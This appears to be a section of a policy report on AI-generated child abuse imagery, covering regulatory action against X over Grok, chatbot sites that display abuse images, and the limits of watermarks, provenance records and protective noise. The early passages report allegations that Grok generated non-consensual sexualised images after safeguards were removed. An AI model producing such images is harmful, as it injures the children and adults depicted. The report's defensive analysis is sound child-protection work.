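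According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in mid-October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties concerning illegal content. Ofcom had made no finding on whether X broke the law. During the investigation, Ofcom discovered that some accounts could reach pornography on X without an age check. X fixed the problem, which Ofcom said wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

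The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had not announced a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of CSAM as a low risk. The EU rules at issue apply to X but not to Grok's separate website and apps, according to AI Forensics, so a ruling against X might leave those products unchanged.

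Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new laws or should enforce the ones it has. A new EU ban on AI tools that create fake nudes took effect the week Vergnolle's article appeared. The Grok case partly supports both approaches. X already had to assess its risks, and faster enforcement might have revealed that it had left Grok out of that assessment. But rules for social networks can't fully control a tool that people use in private, so a rule aimed at the tool itself fills a gap in the older law.

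Other governments acted sooner. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by 12 January and later restored access after the company promised safeguards. California began an investigation on 14 January, and Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the two states accuse the companies, now part of Musk's SpaceX, of removing standard safeguards to attract users. They also allege that Grok can still produce sexualised images of people without their consent. No court has ruled on these claims.

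### Chatbots that display images and tools that merge

Some much smaller services also combine chat with abusive pictures. Over two months in 2025, the IWF acted on 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM on one chatbot website. Some images were in a gallery where users chose a character, and others were behind the chat window or in the chatbots' own picture galleries. Most showed girls who appeared to be 11 to 13. Analysts placed 94% of the images in Category C, the least severe of the three British categories. They have since found chatbot pages that display images of confirmed victims.

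A filter that checked only the conversations on such a site would miss the pictures, and an image filter would miss sexual roleplay about a child. The website showed the images only to visitors who arrived by a particular route, so an ordinary visit might not reveal them. The IWF didn't have the legal power to test whether the chatbots had generated the images. The answer matters for prevention because an operator could delete a fixed gallery once, but a chatbot that generates pictures could keep producing new ones.

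The IWF also reports that single applications now do what used to require several tools. Some newer models can imitate a person's appearance from one photograph, without the extra training that offenders previously needed. Others combine a picture, a sound recording and a written description into a video with a synthetic voice. At least two young people have used Report Remove to report sexual deepfake videos of themselves that appeared to have been made from ordinary selfies.

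These changes make some existing safeguards less useful. Hosting sites can remove models adapted to depict a particular child, but this does little to protect a child whose likeness a general model can copy from one photograph. A company that runs such a model has to check the photograph, the recording and the description together before generating the video, and apply the same check in every app and website that offers the model.

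## Do watermarks, origin records and protective noise work in every modality?

Origin records and watermarks can show that AI made some images, videos and sound recordings, but they are much less useful for short text messages. Neither prevents anyone from creating abuse material, and models that offenders run on their own computers may add no mark. Before sharing real photographs or recordings, people can add protective noise, which is meant to disrupt later alteration by AI. It exists mainly for photographs and voices, and nobody has shown that it reliably protects children.

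### How origin records work

An origin record is information attached to a file. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. A company that generates an image can use it as follows:

1. Its software writes a record of which tool made the image, and sometimes of the request, the pictures the user supplied and any later edits.
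2. The software calculates an exact hash of the image and adds it to the record.
3. The company signs the record with a secret key, which lets anyone check who signed it.
4. When someone opens the image, their software recalculates the hash. If the image or the record has changed since the signing, the check fails.

Thorn points out that an origin record can include the pictures a user started from. This could lead investigators to the ordinary photograph used to make a sexualised image, and so to the child in that photograph.

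The main weakness of origin records is that they are easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploading or downloading a file can separate it from its record. A photograph that has lost its record looks the same as one that never had one. Text copied from a chat has no file to hold a record. Anthropic therefore attaches C2PA records to files that Claude generates but marks text with a watermark, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*.

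A watermark is part of the content, so it is more likely than an origin record to survive copying. But it usually carries much less information, often little more than which company's tools processed the file. OpenAI uses both watermarks and origin records on its images.

### Why short messages can't carry a reliable watermark

A text watermark changes how a program picks words. In a method that University of Maryland researchers published in 2023, the program uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into two lists before choosing each word, then makes words on one list slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

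Suppose the lists are equally long, so that ordinary text contains about 50% favoured words, while marked text contains 70%. If each word is independent, the evidence grows quickly with length:

| Words in the passage | Favoured words expected if marked | Chance that unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% |
| 20 | 14 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.004% |
| 200 | 140 | Less than 0.000001% |

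A watermark could therefore identify a school essay but not a typical chat message. A stranger's question about a child's age may have only five words. Even if all five are words that the watermark favours, one in 32 unmarked messages of that length would also contain only favoured words by chance.

A messaging service could combine 40 such messages from one sender to get 200 words. If a model wrote them all, the expected number of favoured words would be 140, and the mark would be obvious. If the sender wrote half of them, the expected number would fall to 120, which unmarked text reaches about once in 350 cases. That rate would produce too many false alarms on a service with millions of users. The service would also need a detector for every model an offender might use.

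Google's SynthID-Text uses a more elaborate version of this idea. The model draws several candidate words and uses secret scores to choose between them over a series of rounds. In a 2024 experiment with nearly 20 million Gemini replies, Google found no meaningful difference in how users rated marked and unmarked text. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that later rounds contribute less evidence in all existing systems of this type, and finds that weakening each round improves detection overall.

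Anthropic began using a version of SynthID for Claude's text in 2026. It warns that the mark may be undetectable in text that is short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The mark can also appear when Claude only translated or proofread what a person wrote, so a mark on a message to a child is weak evidence of who composed it. Grooming is a crime whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The mark contains no customer identity or conversation data, according to InfoQ (2026), so police would still need the company's account records to identify the sender.

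### How watermarks work in pictures, video and sound

Google's SynthID-Image adds a watermark after a model has generated an image. One neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and another detects the changes. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that this lets Google mark the output of any image model without altering the model. Other systems build the watermark into the generator, so every picture it makes contains one.

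A video watermark can repeat a pattern in every frame or spread it across several. Repetition helps because software can combine faint traces of the pattern from many frames. Averaging 100 frames would make the pattern ten times as clear if the disturbances in each frame were independent, but the real gain is smaller because compression discards fine detail and reuses parts of one frame in the next. Meta's open-source Video Seal reduces computation by calculating the pattern for some frames and copying it to their neighbours.

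An audio watermark slightly changes the strength of certain frequencies, ideally where louder sounds hide the change. Meta's AudioSeal adds a faint signal to the waveform, and its detector gives a separate score to each of the 16,000 measurements in a second of audio. It can therefore locate a cloned sentence inserted into a real recording, which a detector that gave one score for the whole file might miss.

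### How often detectors miss a watermark

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, along with several rival systems, on 10,000 photographic images. They applied 30 common changes, such as compression, and set each detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. These are the shares of marked images that four of the detectors missed:

| System | Developer | Changes of random strength | Changes at full strength |
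|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | Google | 0.02% | 0.28% |
| Watermark Anything | Meta | 9% | 17% |
| Video Seal 1.0, used on still images | Meta | 11% | 23% |
| InvisMark | Microsoft | 30% | 40% |

SynthID's result is impressive, but Google tested its own product, mostly against changes that pictures undergo in everyday use. Deliberate attacks are much harder to withstand. In 2025, University of Waterloo researchers attacked seven image watermarks from academic research and reported that even the most durable was detectable in no more than 43% of the altered pictures. Kale and colleagues list resistance to removal and forgery among the field's most urgent unsolved problems.

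Independent tests of video and audio watermarks have also found serious weaknesses. *VideoMarkBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tested four video watermarks on clips from three generators and found that attackers could defeat them. *AudioMarkBench* (2024) found similar weaknesses in AudioSeal and two other audio systems. A broader 2025 review tested nine audio watermarks, and none survived every kind of distortion. Watermarks are especially hard to preserve in phone calls, because phone networks compress speech and discard some frequencies.

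For text, the Maryland team reported that its watermark could still be detected after people rewrote a passage, if the passage was long enough. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. That is several pages of chat, so the watermark is unlikely to help detect grooming messages.

These tests used different material, attacks and error rates, so their results don't show how the four modalities rank. They do suggest that watermarks are fairly dependable when nobody tries to remove them, so watermarks should work better against teenagers using a ready-made app than against experienced offenders.

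### What a mark can tell an investigator

When a watermark is present, it can be much better evidence than the result from a synthetic-media detector. In the earlier example of police with 10,000 abuse images, 500 of them AI-generated, such a detector wrongly labelled 475 photographs as AI. A watermark detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mislabel about ten. It would also find nearly all 500 generated images if they all carried the watermark.

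The benefit shrinks if few of the images carry a mark. If only 25 of the 500 did, the software would flag about 35, and roughly ten of those would be photographs of real abuse. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more damaged marks. Police would need to know the error rate on files like theirs before using marks to decide which files to open last.

Even a genuine mark doesn't show that a scene is imaginary. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a positive result means AI probably generated or edited the file. A photograph of real abuse could therefore test positive if someone altered part of it with a tool that adds a mark. Kale and colleagues report that robust watermarks that record a history of partial edits don't yet exist. They also warn that people can copy some watermarks onto other images. A forged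 mark on a photograph of abuse could lead investigators to overlook a child who needs help, so they should never close a case based on a mark alone.

A mark can help more directly by showing which company's tool was involved. Police can then ask that company for account records, and its developers can look for the safeguard that failed. A mark may also help a girl prove to her school or family that a nude picture of her is fake.

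Investigators can get these benefits only if they have the detection software. Google opened its SynthID detector to the public in October 2026, for images, video and audio. But according to Rijo, the website bans bulk checking and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. Nobody should upload suspected abuse material to a public website, and members of the public who find it should report it to a hotline. Hotlines and police need detectors they can run on their own secure computers, or at least a lawful way to check files in bulk.

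Thorn recommended in 2024 that companies give hotlines and relevant police units access to any tool needed to identify a model's output. Some companies have begun to offer such access. Law enforcement agencies are among the organisations eligible to use Anthropic's text detector, and OpenAI lets developers and organisations build its checks into their own systems. This access helps child protection least for text, because so much of the relevant material is short messages.

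### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Google's detector recognises only content from companies that use SynthID, which at its public launch were Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. OpenAI's own checker looks only for signals associated with OpenAI's tools. A file with no detected mark may be a photograph, the output of another company's model, or a generated image whose mark has been damaged. A family that checks a suspicious recording and gets a negative result still doesn't know whether the voice is real.

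Companies are marking more kinds of AI-generated content. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May and its audio in July, and began marking text in the European Union in October. European law partly explains this expansion. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to make AI-generated content detectable, with an exception for "very short text", according to Information Age. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code that covers all four modalities and is meant to help companies comply.

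The exception is sensible because a five-word message is too short to contain enough evidence of a watermark. But it means the law provides the least protection for text, where most grooming takes place.

Open-weight models are a bigger gap, because most AI-generated abuse material comes from them and almost none of them adds a durable watermark. Thorn advises their developers to build the watermark into the generator instead of adding it afterwards with separate software. That makes the watermark harder to leave out, but users can still alter the generator. Kale and colleagues want researchers to develop models whose output deteriorates sharply if someone tries to train the watermark away. They also say that watermarks that better resist such training tend to be easier to copy onto other images. Offenders could then forge them, which may be worse for investigators than having no watermark.

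If mainstream services marked their output better, the marks would therefore reveal more about misuse of those services, but not much about material made on private computers. Police could also follow more false leads if they began to assume that unmarked images were real photographs.

### Can protective noise keep a child's photograph from misuse?

Protective noise is meant to act before any abuse image exists. Software alters a child's photograph in ways that people barely notice but that mislead an AI model. If someone then uses a model to edit the photograph, or trains one on it to reproduce the child's appearance, the result should be distorted.

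The best-known project aimed at abuse imagery is Silverer, a prototype that the Australian Federal Police (AFP) and Monash University announced in November 2025. A user would treat photographs with it before posting them online. If an offender later fine-tunes a model on those photographs, the model is supposed to learn the added pattern instead of the person's appearance. The announcement, *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*, describes the intended results as blurry, low in quality or unrecognisable, but gives no success rate. A police commander compared the method to speed bumps and said that no single method was likely to stop misuse.

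Elizabeth Perry, who leads the project, told Information Age that a very committed attacker might try to remove the protection and that the prototype needed a fairly powerful laptop. The team was considering running it on a server instead. That would help families without such a laptop, but they would have to trust the server's operator with their children's photographs.

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, announced a related method in August 2025 with partners including the University of Chicago. The method sets a mathematical limit on how much a model can learn from protected content, according to CSIRO's *New research could block AI learning from your online content*. This is a stronger claim than success in a few trials. But limiting what a model can learn doesn't necessarily stop an existing model from editing a single photograph, which is how many fake nude pictures are made.

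Kale and colleagues cite research in which simple attacks overcame protective noise. A family also has to choose the protection when it posts a photograph, whereas an offender can save the file and wait for a better model. Photographs that are already online have no protection, and schools, relatives and friends may post others. If protection worked on 95% of photographs, independently of one another, and a child had 20 photographs online, there would still be a 64% chance that an offender could use at least one.

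Researchers can lawfully test protective noise only against harmless edits, such as adding a hat, and a tool that prevents those may not prevent harmful ones. For parents, protective noise is therefore an experimental extra. Limiting who can see a photograph is more dependable, although it doesn't prevent misuse by classmates who are allowed to see it.

Kale and colleagues report that methods for protecting video are lacking, even though the Australian announcement refers to protecting videos as well as images. Software would have to add protective noise to every frame without causing visible flicker, and the noise would have to survive video compression. Someone could use a single unprotected frame as the starting image for a fake.

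### Protective noise for voices

Protective noise also works to some extent for recorded speech. AntiFake, a tool that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis presented in 2023, makes small changes to a recording so that cloning software produces a voice that sounds like someone else. The researchers reported a protection rate above 95% against five speech generators. But other researchers found in 2025 that attackers could neutralise much of the protection such tools provide.

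A parent could add protective noise to the soundtrack of a school play recording before posting it, though this would slightly alter the sound. The noise wouldn't protect what the child says in a game's voice chat or on the phone unless software added it live, before anyone could record the speech. The noise would also have to survive the noise suppression and compression that calling apps apply, and leave the child easy to understand.
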